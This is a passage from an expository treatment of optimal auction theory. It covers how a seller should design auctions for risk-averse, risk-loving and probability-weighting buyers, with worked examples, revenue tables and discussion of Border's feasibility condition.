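With a *priority order*, the firm solves the one-buyer problem for the first vendor, then offers the next vendor a menu limited to what is left. The order might reflect the vendors' reputations for paying on time. With *equal caps*, no vendor can get more than a share of 1/n. The firm can then solve the one-buyer problem separately for each vendor, because the shares can't add up to more than one.

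Goswami doesn't compare the revenues, but they are easy to work out for two buyers with types uniform between 1 and 2:

| Rule | Revenue with θq − t | Revenue with θq − t² |
|---|---|---|
| Only the highest type wins | 1.333 | 1.150 |
| Priority order | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Equal caps | 1.000 | 1.414 |

When buyers have utility θq − t, the axiom raises the most revenue and gives Myerson's auction. When they have utility θq − t², equal caps raise more. Every type accepts half the good for a payment of √(1/2) ≈ 0.707, so the seller collects 1.414 from the two buyers. The calculation is the same for an indivisible object if each buyer pays 0.707 for an even chance of winning it.

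The gap grows with the number of buyers. Equal caps earn √n, so nine buyers pay 3 in total. Under lower-efficiency, revenue cannot exceed √2, because only one buyer pays and no type would pay more than √2. The axiom therefore gives poor revenue for the preferences that Goswami uses to illustrate double selling.

### When the axiom is useful

A lower-efficient auction is simple for the buyers, who don't need to know the prior or guess how others will bid. The seller still needs the prior to design the menus, but she can solve a separate one-buyer program for each case instead of one program covering every profile.

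Goswami suggests the approach could be useful when there are many buyers and their number keeps changing. If types are drawn independently from the same prior, the menu depends only on the highest rival type. The seller can therefore prepare a list of menus in advance, one for each possible highest rival type, and use it for any number of buyers. In the square-root example, a buyer whose highest rival has a value of 0.5 gets the same menu whether there are two buyers or ten.

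Adding buyers changes only how often the seller uses each menu. With two buyers, the seller offers a lottery when a buyer's rival has a value below 2/3, which happens two-thirds of the time. With ten buyers, all nine rivals have values below 2/3 only 2.6% of the time, so she almost always sells for certain at the second-highest value.

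## Many risk-averse buyers who maximise expected utility

In the previous section, the menus had to be strategy-proof and losers paid nothing. Maskin and Riley drop both restrictions. Honest reporting only has to be a buyer's best choice on average over the rivals' types, and the seller may charge losers or pay them, which lets her choose how much risk each buyer bears. The best auction fully insures the most eager buyer and makes reluctant buyers pay even when they lose. The first-price auction does neither, but it still earns the seller more than the second-price auction.

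### Utility after winning and after losing

A buyer of type θ who wins and pays t has utility u(−t, θ). A buyer who loses and pays t has utility w(−t), whatever the type. If the buyer wins with probability G, pays b on winning and pays a on losing, expected utility is

G u(−b, θ) + (1 − G) w(−a).

In the main case, the object is worth θ in money, so u(−t, θ) = U(θ − t) and w(−t) = U(−t) for a single concave function U. The model also covers an object of uncertain quality, where a higher θ means the object is more likely to be good.

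Maskin and Riley's Assumption A is mild. Utility is smooth, buyers like money and dislike risk whether they win or lose, and higher types get more out of winning. Assumption B is more restrictive:

- Among winners who have paid the same amount, an extra dollar matters less to a higher type, and this effect weakens as the type rises.
- Each further increase in type adds less utility.
- If a buyer would rather lose than win, an extra dollar matters more to him when he wins.
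- Aversion to risk does not grow too fast with the type.

In the main case, all of this holds if *absolute risk aversion*, −U″/U′, does not rise with wealth.

Two of these conditions together serve as the single-crossing condition. Higher types gain more from winning, and an extra dollar matters less to them once they have won. A higher type therefore needs a smaller increase in the probability of winning to accept a higher price when it wins.

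### Why the first-price auction earns more

In a first-price auction, a buyer who bids like type x wins with probability G(x) and gains θ − b(x). If honest bidding is optimal, and losing gives zero utility, the bid must rise with the type at the rate

b′(θ) = (G′/G) × U(θ − b)/U′(θ − b).

For a risk-neutral buyer the last factor is θ − b, and for a buyer with square-root utility it is 2(θ − b). With two buyers and the uniform prior, G(θ) = θ, which gives the bids of θ/2 and 2θ/3 from the earlier examples. With n buyers, those with square-root utility bid as risk-neutral buyers would against twice as many rivals.

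The square-root buyers' bids earn the seller 4/9 without a reserve, more than the 5/12 from a second-price auction with its best reserve.

Maskin and Riley's general proof compares the first-price bid with B(θ), the average price that a winner of type θ pays in a second-price auction with the same reserve. B rises at the rate (G′/G)(θ − B). For any strictly concave U with U(0) = 0, U(x)/U′(x) exceeds x, so the first-price bid rises faster than B whenever the two are equal. Every type above the reserve therefore pays more on average in the first-price auction. A risk-averse seller has a further reason to prefer the first-price auction, because the winner's type fully determines the price.

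The proof compares symmetric equilibria. With two buyers, the second-price auction also has asymmetric equilibria, in which one buyer bids very aggressively and the other bids low, but the seller earns less in all of them.

Risk-averse buyers would pay for insurance, so the seller might try to sell it to them. In a *perfect insurance auction*, the highest type still wins, but the payments leave each buyer equally well off whether they win or lose. With two buyers and the uniform prior, a winner of type θ pays θ − θ²/2 and a loser of type θ receives θ²/2, so both end up θ²/2 better off. This auction earns 1/3, less than the 4/9 a first-price auction earns. Maskin and Riley prove that, in the main case, perfect insurance earns the same as a second-price auction with the same reserve. The seller collects a premium for the insurance, but this gain is offset because insured buyers have less to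 fear from bidding low.

### When risk aversion lowers bids

The usual explanation for why risk-averse buyers bid more in first-price auctions is that they are insuring themselves against losing. Pease and Whitmeyer (2026), in *On Risk Aversion in Auctions*, work out when this explanation is correct. They call one bid *safer* than another if, whatever a buyer believes about his rivals, when he prefers that bid he still prefers it after becoming more risk-averse.

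Suppose a buyer with value 0.6 compares bids of 0.3 and 0.4. If the highest rival bid is below 0.3, he gains 0.3 with the lower bid and 0.2 with the higher one. If it is between 0.3 and 0.4, he gains nothing with the lower bid and 0.2 with the higher one. The higher bid is safer because it gives up some gain in the first case to avoid gaining nothing in the second.

In general, a higher first-price bid is safer provided that winning never leaves the buyer worse off than losing, and that the wins he would also get with the lower bid are at least as profitable as the extra wins from the higher bid. Both conditions hold when the buyer knows what the object is worth to him and what he gets if he loses.

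The first condition can fail when the object's value is uncertain. Suppose a buyer in a second-price auction has 100 in the bank and utility equal to the square root of final wealth. The object will turn out to be worth 0 or 80, with equal probability. A risk-neutral buyer would bid the average, 40. This buyer bids 36, because paying 36 leaves him with 64 or 144, which gives an expected utility of (8 + 12)/2 = 10, the same as keeping his 100. A higher bid makes it more likely that he exchanges a certain 100 for a gamble, so the lower bid is safer here. Pease and Whitmeyer show that both effects carry over to equilibrium bids.

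This doesn't contradict Maskin and Riley, whose revenue ranking also covers uncertain quality. They compare revenue from two auctions with the same buyers, while Pease and Whitmeyer compare revenue from buyers who differ in risk aversion. The first-price auction can raise more revenue than the other auction even when risk aversion lowers revenue in both.

### Reserve prices

With risk-neutral buyers and a risk-neutral seller, the best reserve is the same in first-price and second-price auctions. Hu, Matthews and Zou (2010), in *Risk Aversion and Optimal Reserve Prices in First and Second-Price Auctions*, prove that if the buyers or the seller are risk-averse, the best reserve is lower in the first-price auction. The best first-price reserve is also lower for a more risk-averse group of buyers than for a less risk-averse one if the two groups differ enough in risk aversion, or if at least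 one group's absolute risk aversion doesn't rise with wealth and the prior satisfies a mild condition. The buyers' risk aversion doesn't affect the best reserve in a second-price auction.

Raising the reserve costs the seller the same lost sales in both auctions. The benefit in a first-price auction is that everyone above the reserve bids more, and risk-averse buyers raise their bids by less. With two square-root buyers, the uniform prior and a reserve of r, type θ bids

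2θ/3 + r³/(3θ²).

If the reserve is 0.4 and the seller raises it slightly, a buyer with value 0.8 raises their bid by a quarter of that amount, whereas a risk-neutral buyer would raise it by half. The best reserve is 1/e, or about 0.368, compared with 1/2 for risk-neutral buyers. It raises revenue from 0.444 with no reserve to 0.456.

With three such buyers, revenue is (3/5)(1 − r⁵), so the seller does best with no reserve. She then earns 0.6, compared with 0.531 from a second-price auction with its best reserve. So Riley and Samuelson's result that the best reserve doesn't depend on the number of buyers fails here. Hu and colleagues prove that for smooth utilities the best reserve exceeds the seller's own value for the object. Their theorem doesn't cover the square root because it is infinitely steep at zero gain.

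The buyers may also prefer the first-price auction. According to Hu and colleagues, buyers with constant absolute risk aversion are indifferent between the two auctions with the same reserve. Since the seller sets a lower reserve in the first-price auction, these buyers prefer it.

### Insurance against deterrence

An example with two types shows why the seller shouldn't insure everyone. Two buyers each value the object at 60 or 100 with equal probability. Their utility from a net gain of x is −2^(−x/40), which has constant absolute risk aversion, so their attitude to a given gamble doesn't depend on their wealth. The buyer with the higher value wins, and ties are broken at random. High types then win with probability 3/4 and low types with probability 1/4.

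Suppose first that nobody bears any risk. A low type pays 60 if he wins and nothing if he loses, so he gains nothing either way. A high type who posed as a low type would have a 1/4 chance of gaining 40, which is worth as much to him as 7.71 for certain. To deter this, the seller must leave him a gain of 7.71 whether he wins or loses. She earns 82.29 on average from the two buyers together.

The seller can do better by charging low types 38.44 if they win and 5.71 if they lose. A low type then has a 1/4 chance of gaining 21.56 and a 3/4 chance of losing 5.71, which he finds as good as staying out. On average, the seller now collects 13.89 from a low type, down from 15. But posing as a low type is now worth only 5.19 to a high type, so she collects 2.51 more from each high type, and total revenue rises to 83.70. With risk-neutral buyers she would earn 80.

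Kumru and Yektas (2008) derive these payments in *Optimal Multi-Object Auctions with Risk Averse Buyers*, which is mainly about selling two objects. They prove that in a two-type model with constant absolute risk aversion, the seller fully insures high types and compensates them if they lose, while low types pay whether they win or lose.

The extra risk deters high types because their value of 100 makes the difference between winning and losing larger. The first-price auction puts the most risk on the wrong buyers, the most eager ones, because they have the most to gain from winning and get nothing if they lose.

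### Which winning probabilities are possible

With many types, the seller chooses three functions: the winning probability G(θ) and the payments b(θ) and a(θ). She also has to check that a single object is enough to deliver G. For buyers who share the same prior, Border's condition is

n ∫_y^1 G(θ)f(θ) dθ ≤ 1 − F(y)ⁿ for every y.

The left side adds up the n buyers' chances of having a type above y and winning, so it is the probability that the object goes to a buyer whose type is above y. That requires at least one such buyer, and the right side is the probability that there is one.

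In the earlier example of two buyers with uniform types, promising the object to every type above 1/2 would make the left side 1 and the right side 3/4. The seller can promise each of these types a 3/4 chance by choosing between them at random whenever both buyers are above 1/2.

This argument shows that the condition is necessary. Maskin and Riley prove that it is also sufficient if G never falls as the type rises. They start with a G that rises in finitely many steps and an auction that treats all types on the same step as tied. They then shift winning chances between neighbouring steps until the chances match G, and extend the result to other functions by taking limits. Matthews conjectured a general version in 1984, and Border proved it in 1991. *Implementation of Reduced Form Mechanisms* (Hart and Reny, 2015) gives a simple proof and an equivalent condition based on stochastic dominance,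 which compares how spread out two distributions are.

### The seller's problem as a control problem

Let V(θ) be the expected utility of an honest buyer. If honesty is optimal, V rises at the rate

V′(θ) = G(θ) u₂(−b(θ), θ),

where u₂ is the rate at which a winner's utility rises with the type. For a risk-neutral buyer u₂ = 1, which gives the earlier envelope formula. In the main case u₂ = U′(θ − b), the value of an extra dollar to a winner. The seller now has two ways to limit the gains that higher types keep. She can serve lower types less often, or she can lower the price they pay on winning, which reduces U′, and recover part of the money from them when they lose.

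The seller maximises n ∫[Gb + (1 − G)a]f dθ, subject to this equation, voluntary participation by the lowest type, and Border's condition. This is a *control problem* in which the buyer's type takes the place of time.

The equation for V′ ensures only that no buyer gains from a small lie. Maskin and Riley show that if the density doesn't fall too steeply, G and b both rise with the type at the solution, and no buyer then gains from a large lie either. In the risk-neutral limit, this density condition requires the prior to be regular. If the condition fails, the optimal G can fall as the type rises in places. John Moore replaced the condition with stronger assumptions on preferences and included constraints against every downward lie in the problem.

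As with one buyer, the seller gains nothing by making the price on winning random. A random payment on losing doesn't help either. It costs her a risk premium and doesn't deter buyers from misreporting their types, because all types have the same utility when they lose.

A random price can help the seller, however, if higher types are much more risk-averse. In Maskin and Riley's counterexample, the low type is risk-neutral and the high type has utility log(1 + θ − t) on winning. Let their values be 1 and 3. The seller offers a choice between a fixed price of 3 and a random price that is 4 with probability 1/4 and zero otherwise. The low type accepts the random price, which averages 1. The high type rejects it because paying 4 would give him utility log 0, or minus infinity. He pays the fixed price of 3 instead, so the seller captures the full value from both types.

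### Constant absolute risk aversion

Matthews (1983), in *Selling to risk averse buyers with unobservable tastes*, studied buyers with constant absolute risk aversion. As Kumru and Yektas explain, he found conditions that are necessary and sufficient for an auction to be optimal. The conditions in Maskin and Riley's more general model are only necessary.

The following calculation shows why this case is easier. Let utility be −e^(−rx), where r is the absolute risk aversion. If an honest buyer's expected utility is −D(θ), the condition on V′ becomes a condition on the percentage change in D. Let A = e^(−r(θ−b))/D and B = e^(ra)/D, which measure how bad winning and losing are relative to the average, so that GA + (1 − G)B = 1. A fully insured buyer has A = B = 1, and a buyer who is better off winning has A below 1. Then D′/D = −rGA. Taking logarithms separates the types, and the expected revenue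 from one buyer is the average over the prior of

θG + [G ln A + (1 − G) ln B]/r − GA(1 − F)/f.

The middle term is the cost of making the buyer bear risk. It is never positive and is zero only under full insurance. The last term is the rent the seller must leave to higher types, which she can reduce by setting A below 1. As r approaches zero, the middle term vanishes and A approaches 1, which leaves G times the virtual value.

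For a given G, the best compromise satisfies

1/A − 1/B = r(1 − F)/f.

The right side is zero for the highest type, who is therefore fully insured.

With this compromise, a small increase in G raises revenue at the rate b − a. So if a type wins with probability between zero and one and Border's condition doesn't bind, the seller charges that type the same amount whether it wins or loses. Revenue is concave in G, so a solution to the first-order conditions is optimal.

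A buyer with r = 4 would accept about 0.17 for certain instead of an even chance of gaining 1. With two such buyers and the uniform prior, the seller refuses types below 0.327. Between 0.327 and 0.378, a buyer's probability of winning rises with their type from zero to 0.378. Above 0.378, the highest type wins.

| Type | Winning probability | Payment on winning | Payment on losing |
|---|---|---|---|
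| 0.30 | 0 | none | 0 |
| 0.35 | 20% | 0.040 | 0.040 |
| 0.50 | 50% | 0.238 | 0.099 |
| 0.70 | 70% | 0.487 | 0.090 |
| 0.90 | 90% | 0.683 | −0.099 |
| 1.00 | 100% | 0.704 | −0.296 |

This auction earns about 0.466. The first-price auction earns 0.437 with its best reserve of 0.418, and the second-price auction earns 0.417 with a reserve of 1/2. In this auction, the seller keeps the object about 12% of the time, compared with 25% if the buyers were risk-neutral.

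### Who pays, who is insured and who is refused

Maskin and Riley prove that most features of this table hold generally under their assumptions.

Among types with some chance of winning, higher types win more often and pay more when they win. The seller also earns more from them on average, even though eager buyers receive money when they lose. In the example, she collects an average of 0.17 from type 0.5 and 0.60 from type 0.9.

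Every type who might win, except the highest, is strictly better off winning than losing. Type 0.5, for example, gains 0.262 by winning and loses 0.099 otherwise. This gap deters higher types from imitating lower ones, because winning is worth more to higher types and so the gap they would face is wider.

Only the highest possible type, type 1, is fully insured, so he ends up 0.296 better off whether or not he wins. Making him bear risk would deter nobody, because no buyer has a higher type. With one buyer this result generally fails, because a sufficiently eager buyer gets the object for certain and has no risk to insure.

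Buyers with types just above the cutoff pay a penalty if they lose, and at first the penalty rises with the type. Buyers with types near the top receive a subsidy if they lose, provided that full insurance leaves them equally happy whether they win or lose, as it does in the main case. In the example, the penalty becomes a subsidy at a type of about 0.84. Maskin and Riley suggest a non-refundable entry fee as a simple way to make losers pay.

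In the main case, if absolute risk aversion doesn't rise with wealth, a buyer never pays less when winning than when losing, and pays strictly more when winning if risk aversion falls with wealth. Under the same condition, types below some positive cutoff have no chance of winning.

Risk works as a deterrent only if an extra dollar matters less to higher types once they have won. If utility is θ − v(t) on winning and −v(t) on losing, with v convex, an extra dollar matters equally to all types who have paid the same. A gamble over payments then deters nobody, so the seller should charge the same whether the buyer wins or loses. The earlier utility θq − t² has this form, so the seller loses nothing by charging these buyers a single payment.

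### Buyers who like risk

*Optimal Mechanism Design with Risk-loving Agents* (Nikolova, Pountourakis and Yang, 2018) studies the risk-loving counterpart of constant absolute risk aversion, in which a net gain of x gives utility e^(αx) − 1 for some positive α. These buyers prefer a gamble to receiving its average for certain. Hinnosaar showed that a seller can extract unlimited revenue from such buyers by charging an enormous amount with a tiny probability, so Nikolova and colleagues cap payments.

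With one buyer and a well-behaved prior, the best mechanism offers the object for certain at a single random price. If α = 1, the prior is uniform and the cap is 2, the seller charges 2 with probability 0.414 and otherwise nothing. Types above 0.443 accept, although the average price of 0.83 is more than the object is worth to many of them. The seller earns 0.461 on average, compared with 0.25 from a risk-neutral buyer.

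The risk-averse buyer faces fixed payments and an uncertain chance of winning, while the risk-loving buyer faces a random payment and gets the object for certain. The lowest type served satisfies the same equation in both problems if α = r:

(e^(rθ) − 1)/r = (1 − F)/f.

With several risk-loving buyers and a high enough cap, Nikolova and colleagues find that a *loser-pay auction* is optimal. The highest type wins and pays nothing, while the losers make random payments. The seller widens the gap between winning and losing for everyone, whereas with risk-averse buyers she closes it at the top. These simple mechanisms are not always optimal for other convex utilities.

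### What the seller has to know

Under constant absolute risk aversion, a seller with a regular prior needs to know (1 − F)/f at every type who might win, and no longer just the reserve, because this ratio determines how much risk each type should bear. In the example, the object goes to the highest type above 0.378, much as in a second-price auction, but the payments depend on the whole prior above that cutoff.

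She also has to know r. If r were 2 instead of 4, she would refuse types below 0.396 instead of 0.327, and the highest type would win above 0.457 instead of 0.378. The payments would change for every type above the cutoff.

For other utilities, the seller can no longer choose each type's bundle separately. The surplus she leaves a buyer changes his attitude to further risk, so the best bundle for one type depends on the bundles for the types below it. She therefore has to solve for the three functions together.

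Buyers in a first-price auction also need to know more than the prior, because each must account for how risk aversion affects the rivals' bids.

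## Many buyers with constant risk aversion

A buyer whose utility is linear in money can still dislike risk because of how he weighs probabilities. In that case, the surplus the seller leaves him doesn't affect his attitude to further risk. Gershkov, Moldovanu and colleagues (2022), in *Optimal Auctions: Non-expected Utility and Constant Risk Aversion*, found the optimal auction for any number of identical buyers of this kind. The seller insures every buyer completely, which means paying the losers, and she sells to some types that Myerson's auction would exclude.

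### Weighting probabilities instead of money

In 1987 the economist Menahem Yaari proposed a "dual" theory of choice under risk, in which people distort probabilities and leave amounts of money alone. A buyer with dual preferences starts from the worst outcome of a gamble and adds each further gain, multiplied by a weight g(p) that depends on the probability p of that gain. A gamble that pays a with probability p, and a smaller amount b otherwise, is worth

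b + g(p)(a − b).

The weighting g rises from g(0) = 0 to g(1) = 1, and the buyer is risk-averse if g is convex. With g(p) = p², an even chance of gaining 100 is worth 25, and an even chance of gaining or losing 100 is worth −100 + 200/4 = −50.

Under *constant risk aversion*, adding 10 to every outcome of a gamble makes it worth 10 more to the buyer, and doubling every outcome makes it worth twice as much. Making either change to two gambles doesn't affect which one the buyer prefers. Under expected utility, only a risk-neutral buyer has constant risk aversion.

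The theory was partly a response to choices that expected utility can't explain. Chawla and colleagues recall the best-known example, the Allais paradox. Most people prefer a certain million dollars to a gamble that pays one million with probability 89%, five million with probability 10% and nothing with probability 1%. Yet most also prefer a 10% chance of five million to an 11% chance of one million. The weighting g(p) = p³ produces both choices. Under it, the first gamble is worth about 0.974 million dollars, less than the certain million. The 10% chance of five million is worth about 5,000 dollars, and the 11% chance of one million about 1,300.

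Constant risk aversion also fits small stakes better than a smooth utility function. The buyer with r = 4 in the previous section would give up 0.33 on average to avoid the risk in an even chance of gaining 1, but only 0.005 if the possible gain were 0.1. With g(p) = p², the buyer would give up 0.25 and 0.025, in proportion to the stakes. Economists call this *first-order* risk aversion. Gershkov and colleagues argue that it suits auctions, where the object is usually worth little compared with the buyer's wealth. They cite studies of home and car insurance in which people pay well over the average loss to cover moderate risks.

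Their results cover more than Yaari's theory, because the seller only needs to know how buyers value gambles with two outcomes. Several other theories agree with Yaari's on such gambles, for some weighting g. One is a version of loss aversion in which losses count twice as much as gains. In another, a buyer values a gamble at its mean minus half the average distance from the mean. Both give g(p) = p².

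### Why the seller insures everyone

Two lottery tickets illustrate the property behind full insurance. One pays 100 if a coin lands heads, the other pays 100 if it lands tails, and each is worth 25 to a buyer with g(p) = p². Together they pay 100 for certain, so the pair is worth 100, more than the 50 the tickets are worth separately. If both tickets paid on heads, the pair would be worth 50. Gershkov, Moldovanu and colleagues (2020) explain the general rule in *Optimal Auctions for Dual Risk Averse Bidders*, an earlier version of the paper. The values of two gambles add up when the gambles rise and fall together. Otherwise, one gamble may offset some of the risk in the other, so the two together are worth at least as much as the sum of their separate values.

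For any incentive-compatible auction, let V(θ) be the sure amount that an honest buyer of type θ finds as good as taking part. Suppose the seller keeps the rule for who wins but changes the payments, so that a winner of type θ pays θ − V(θ) and a loser receives V(θ). An honest buyer then gains V(θ) whether they win or lose.

An honest buyer is exactly as well off as before. The seller earns at least as much, since she no longer has to compensate him for any risk he bore.

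A buyer who lies about his type does no better than before either. Suppose type θ poses as a lower type s. He gets whatever an honest type s would get, plus θ − s whenever he wins. In the original auction, these two gambles might partly offset each other. In the new auction, the first is a sure amount and can't offset the second, so an insured buyer has the least to gain from lying. The argument for a higher s is the same, except that winning then brings a loss of s − θ.

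This fails for the buyers in Maskin and Riley's model. If a fully insured buyer understates his type by a small amount d and would then win with probability x, the lie gives him a small gamble. With a smooth utility function, he values this gamble at almost its average, xd, as a risk-neutral buyer would, so his risk aversion does not help the seller deter the lie. Gershkov and colleagues prove that full insurance earns her no more than the risk-neutral formula gives, which is why she exposes those buyers to risk. A buyer with weighting g values the same gamble at only g(x)d, however small d is.

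The reduction to direct mechanisms needs care here because people who distort probabilities may change their plans during an auction, and a seller could exploit this if the auction has several rounds. Gershkov and colleagues rule this out by assuming that the auction has a single round or that buyers can commit to a plan.

### From insurance to a revenue formula

Let x(θ) be the interim winning probability of type θ. We can write the seller's revenue in terms of x alone.

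We start with the temptation to lie. A buyer of type θ who poses as a lower type s gets V(s) for certain and a further θ − s with probability x(s), so honesty requires

V(θ) ≥ V(s) + (θ − s)g(x(s)).

Letting s approach θ shows that V must rise at a rate of at least g(x(θ)). Overstating the type creates a possible loss instead of a possible gain, and the same reasoning gives an upper limit of 1 − g(1 − x(θ)). For a risk-neutral buyer, both limits equal x(θ), so the winning probability determines the rate. With g(p) = p² and a winning probability of 1/2, V may rise at any rate between 1/4 and 3/4. Revenue equivalence therefore fails, and the seller chooses the lowest rate, g(x(θ)).

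A buyer of type θ has the same gain V(θ) whether he wins or loses, so he pays the seller θ − V(θ) when he wins and receives V(θ) from her when he loses. He wins with probability x(θ), so his average payment is θx(θ) − V(θ).

Finally, we average over the prior. If type 0 gains nothing, the calculation is the same as for a risk-neutral buyer, except that V rises at the rate g(x) instead of x. The expected revenue from one buyer is therefore the average over the prior of

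θx − ((1 − F)/f)g(x).

With g(x) = x, this is the virtual value times the winning probability. In general, the first term is still linear in x, but the rent the seller leaves to higher types is not. Any x that never falls as the type rises is compatible with truthful reporting.

The 2020 version treated the lowest rate as the only possible one. The later version corrects this and traces the same mistake to an earlier claim of payoff equivalence by Volij. The optimal auction doesn't change, because the seller would choose the lowest rate anyway.

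### One buyer

Let g(x) = x² and let types be uniform between 0 and 1. Laboratory auctions by Goeree, Holt and Palfrey support a quadratic weighting, according to Gershkov and colleagues. The revenue from type θ is

θx − (1 − θ)x².

With one buyer, the seller can maximise this for each type separately. The best winning probability for type θ is θ/(2(1 − θ)) up to θ = 2/3, where it reaches 1. All higher types get the object for certain.

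| Type | Winning probability | Payment on winning | Received on losing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21% | 0.296 | 0.004 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 0.472 | 0.028 |
| 0.6 | 75% | 0.533 | 0.067 |
| 2/3 and above | 100% | 0.549 | none |

Expected revenue is (ln 3)/4, or about 0.275, compared with 0.25 from the best fixed price. Every positive type wins with some probability, whereas a risk-neutral buyer with a type below 1/2 would never win. The rent that higher types gain from a small winning probability x is proportional to x², so it is negligible compared with θx when x is small enough.

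Type 0.6 illustrates how the insurance deters lying. A buyer of this type gains 0.067 if he is honest. If he posed as type 0.5, he would get 0.028 for certain and an even chance of a further 0.1. That chance is worth 0.025 to him, so lying would yield 0.053.

A risk-neutral buyer would value the same chance at 0.05 and would lie. If the seller offered him this menu by mistake, she would earn 2/9 (about 0.222), which is less than she would earn from a fixed price. But if the buyer is more risk-averse than she thinks, lying is even less attractive, so he still reports honestly and she earns what she expected. A seller who is unsure of g can therefore design the menu for the least risk-averse weighting she considers possible.

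The seller also needs to know less about the prior to choose the winning probabilities than in the square-root example without compensation. A type's winning probability now depends only on θf(θ)/(1 − F(θ)), whereas in that example it depended on the winning probabilities of all other types. The payments still depend on the winning probabilities of lower types.

### If the seller can't compensate losers

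Chawla and colleagues study the same kind of buyer but don't allow the seller to pay him. With g(x) = x² and uniform types, their problem is the square-root example again, where the best menu earns about 0.268. Allowing the seller to compensate losers adds about 0.007.

Without compensation, the seller can't remove all risk, but Chawla and colleagues prove that she needs only lotteries with two outcomes, in which the buyer either gets the object at a set price or gets nothing and pays nothing. The buyer's utility always rises with his value at a rate between g(x) and 1 − g(1 − x), the same limits as above. A two-outcome lottery achieves the lower limit, and a more complicated lottery makes his utility rise faster.

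Their guarantee is that, for any prior, the best risk-neutral price earns at least a fraction g(x)(1 − x) of the optimum, for every probability x. The best guarantee is the area of the largest rectangle that fits under the graph of g with one side along the right-hand edge, x = 1.

The proof splits the menu at winning probability x. Lotteries below x can bring in at most a share x of the optimal revenue, since otherwise the seller could earn more than the optimum by scaling them up. Buyers with higher winning probabilities face less risk, so the seller can't earn much more from them than from risk-neutral buyers.

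For g(x) = x², the largest rectangle has area 4/27, so the guarantee is only 15%. With uniform types, however, the fixed price earns 93% of the optimum.

### Two or more identical buyers

With several buyers, the winning probabilities must also satisfy Border's condition, which for identical buyers is one inequality for each cutoff type. Gershkov and colleagues first show that treating identical buyers alike is optimal when g is convex. Revenue is then concave in the winning probabilities, so taking an auction that treats buyers unequally and averaging it over all ways of swapping their roles never lowers revenue.

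In the optimal auction, a buyer with a low type wins with the same probability as if they were the only buyer. At higher types, that probability exceeds the buyer's chance of having the highest type, so the seller can't deliver it, and the buyer with the highest type wins.

With two buyers, g(x) = x² and uniform types, a buyer of type θ has the higher type with probability θ. The one-buyer solution θ/(2(1 − θ)) is below θ when θ is below 1/2. So the buyer with the higher type θ wins for certain if θ is above 1/2, and with probability 1/(2(1 − θ)) if θ is below 1/2.

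| Type | Winning probability | Payment on winning | Received on losing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21% | 0.296 | 0.004 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 0.472 | 0.028 |
| 0.7 | 70% | 0.599 | 0.101 |
| 0.9 | 90% | 0.670 | 0.230 |

The auction earns about 0.503, and the seller keeps the object only 5.7% of the time. If the buyers were risk neutral, she would keep it a quarter of the time, because buyers with types below 1/2 would never win.

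The theorem assumes that θ − g′(Fⁿ⁻¹)(1 − F)/f, the marginal revenue when the highest type always wins, never falls as the type rises. In this example it equals 2θ² − θ, which falls for types below 1/4. The solution is still optimal because the proof only requires that the positive part of this expression never falls, and the expression is negative for types between 0 and 1/2.

If both types are low, the seller uses a lottery, so she sometimes keeps the object and pays both buyers, although she would rather sell. Nobody can easily check afterwards that she drew the lottery honestly. Gershkov and colleagues point to a theorem that guarantees there is a rule without lotteries that gives each type the same probability of winning as it has with the lottery. In this example, one such rule is that if the higher type θ is below 1/2, it wins only when the rival's type is below θ/(2(1 − θ)). A buyer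 of type 0.4 then beats a rival of type 0.3, but if the rival's type is 0.35, nobody wins.

With three or more such buyers, the seller doesn't need this either, because the highest type always wins. Sellers who can't pay losers do worse. Gershkov and colleagues show that if the prior has an increasing hazard rate and the object may go only to the highest type, their best choice is a first-price auction with a suitable reserve. A buyer in a first-price auction knows what he will pay if he wins and pays nothing if he loses.

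| Buyers | Optimum for risk-neutral buyers | First-price auction, g(x) = x² | Optimum, g(x) = x² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.275 |
| 2 | 0.417 | 0.456 | 0.503 |
| 3 | 0.531 | 0.600 | 0.650 |

When buyers are less risk averse, the seller again excludes some types. With g(x) = (x² + x)/2 and three buyers, the seller never sells to types below 1/3. For a type between 1/3 and 0.397, the probability of winning is lower than the probability of being the highest type. If the highest type is above 0.397, that buyer wins. More generally, Gershkov and colleagues prove that revenue rises with risk aversion and with the number of buyers, and that the middle interval vanishes as the number of buyers grows.

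Some real auctions reward losers. In a *premium auction*, one or more of the highest losing bidders receive a payment. The format dates from the Middle Ages, and sellers still use it for houses, land and machinery. It resembles the optimal auction in that low types receive almost nothing when they lose. Other economists explain premiums differently, for instance as a way to draw weak bidders into competition with strong ones. Gershkov and colleagues suggest that compensation would be more common if laws or budgets did not prevent sellers from paying losers.

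### Unlike buyers and Border's condition

Buyers may differ in their priors or in their weightings, and the seller may then want to give them different winning probabilities. This makes it harder to check whether one object is enough. It helps to replace each type by its *rank* u = F(θ), the probability that the same buyer's type would have been lower. Ranks are uniform between 0 and 1 for every buyer. Border's condition now needs a separate cutoff uᵢ for each buyer:

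∫ x₁(u) du from u₁ to 1 + … + ∫ xₙ(u) du from uₙ to 1 ≤ 1 − u₁u₂…uₙ.

As before, the object can't go to a buyer above his cutoff more often than such a buyer exists.

Checking only common cutoffs is no longer enough. Suppose the seller promises Alice the object whenever her rank is above 0.5, and promises Bob a 60% chance whenever his rank is above 0.6. These promises pass the test at every common cutoff. But with a cutoff of 0.5 for Alice and 0.6 for Bob, the left side, which is the probability that the seller must deliver the object, is 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.74. The right side, which is the probability that at least one of them qualifies, is only 1 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.70, so the seller cannot keep both promises.

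The number of tests grows quickly with n when the buyers differ. If we try 100 cutoffs for each buyer, identical buyers require 100 tests, two different buyers require 10,000, and three require a million.

Andreyanov and colleagues prove that testing cutoffs along a single curve is enough if each buyer's winning probability never falls as his type rises. The curve consists of the cutoffs at which uᵢxᵢ(uᵢ) is the same for all buyers, where uᵢ is buyer i's cutoff and xᵢ(uᵢ) is his winning probability at that cutoff.

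To see why, we hold the right side of the inequality fixed and look for the cutoffs that make the left side largest. If we lower one buyer's cutoff by 1% and raise another's by 1%, the product of all the cutoffs barely changes, so neither does the right side. The left side gains 1% of the first buyer's uᵢxᵢ(uᵢ) and loses 1% of the second's. If uᵢxᵢ(uᵢ) differs between two buyers, we can therefore make the test harder to pass by lowering the cutoff of the buyer for whom it is larger and raising the other's. The hardest tests are those where uᵢxᵢ(uᵢ) is the same for all buyers.

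If a winning probability jumps, the cutoff stays at the jump while the product passes through the values in between. In the example, Alice's winning probability jumps from 0 to 1 at rank 0.5, and Bob's jumps from 0 to 0.6 at rank 0.6. The curve ends at these two cutoffs, where the test fails.

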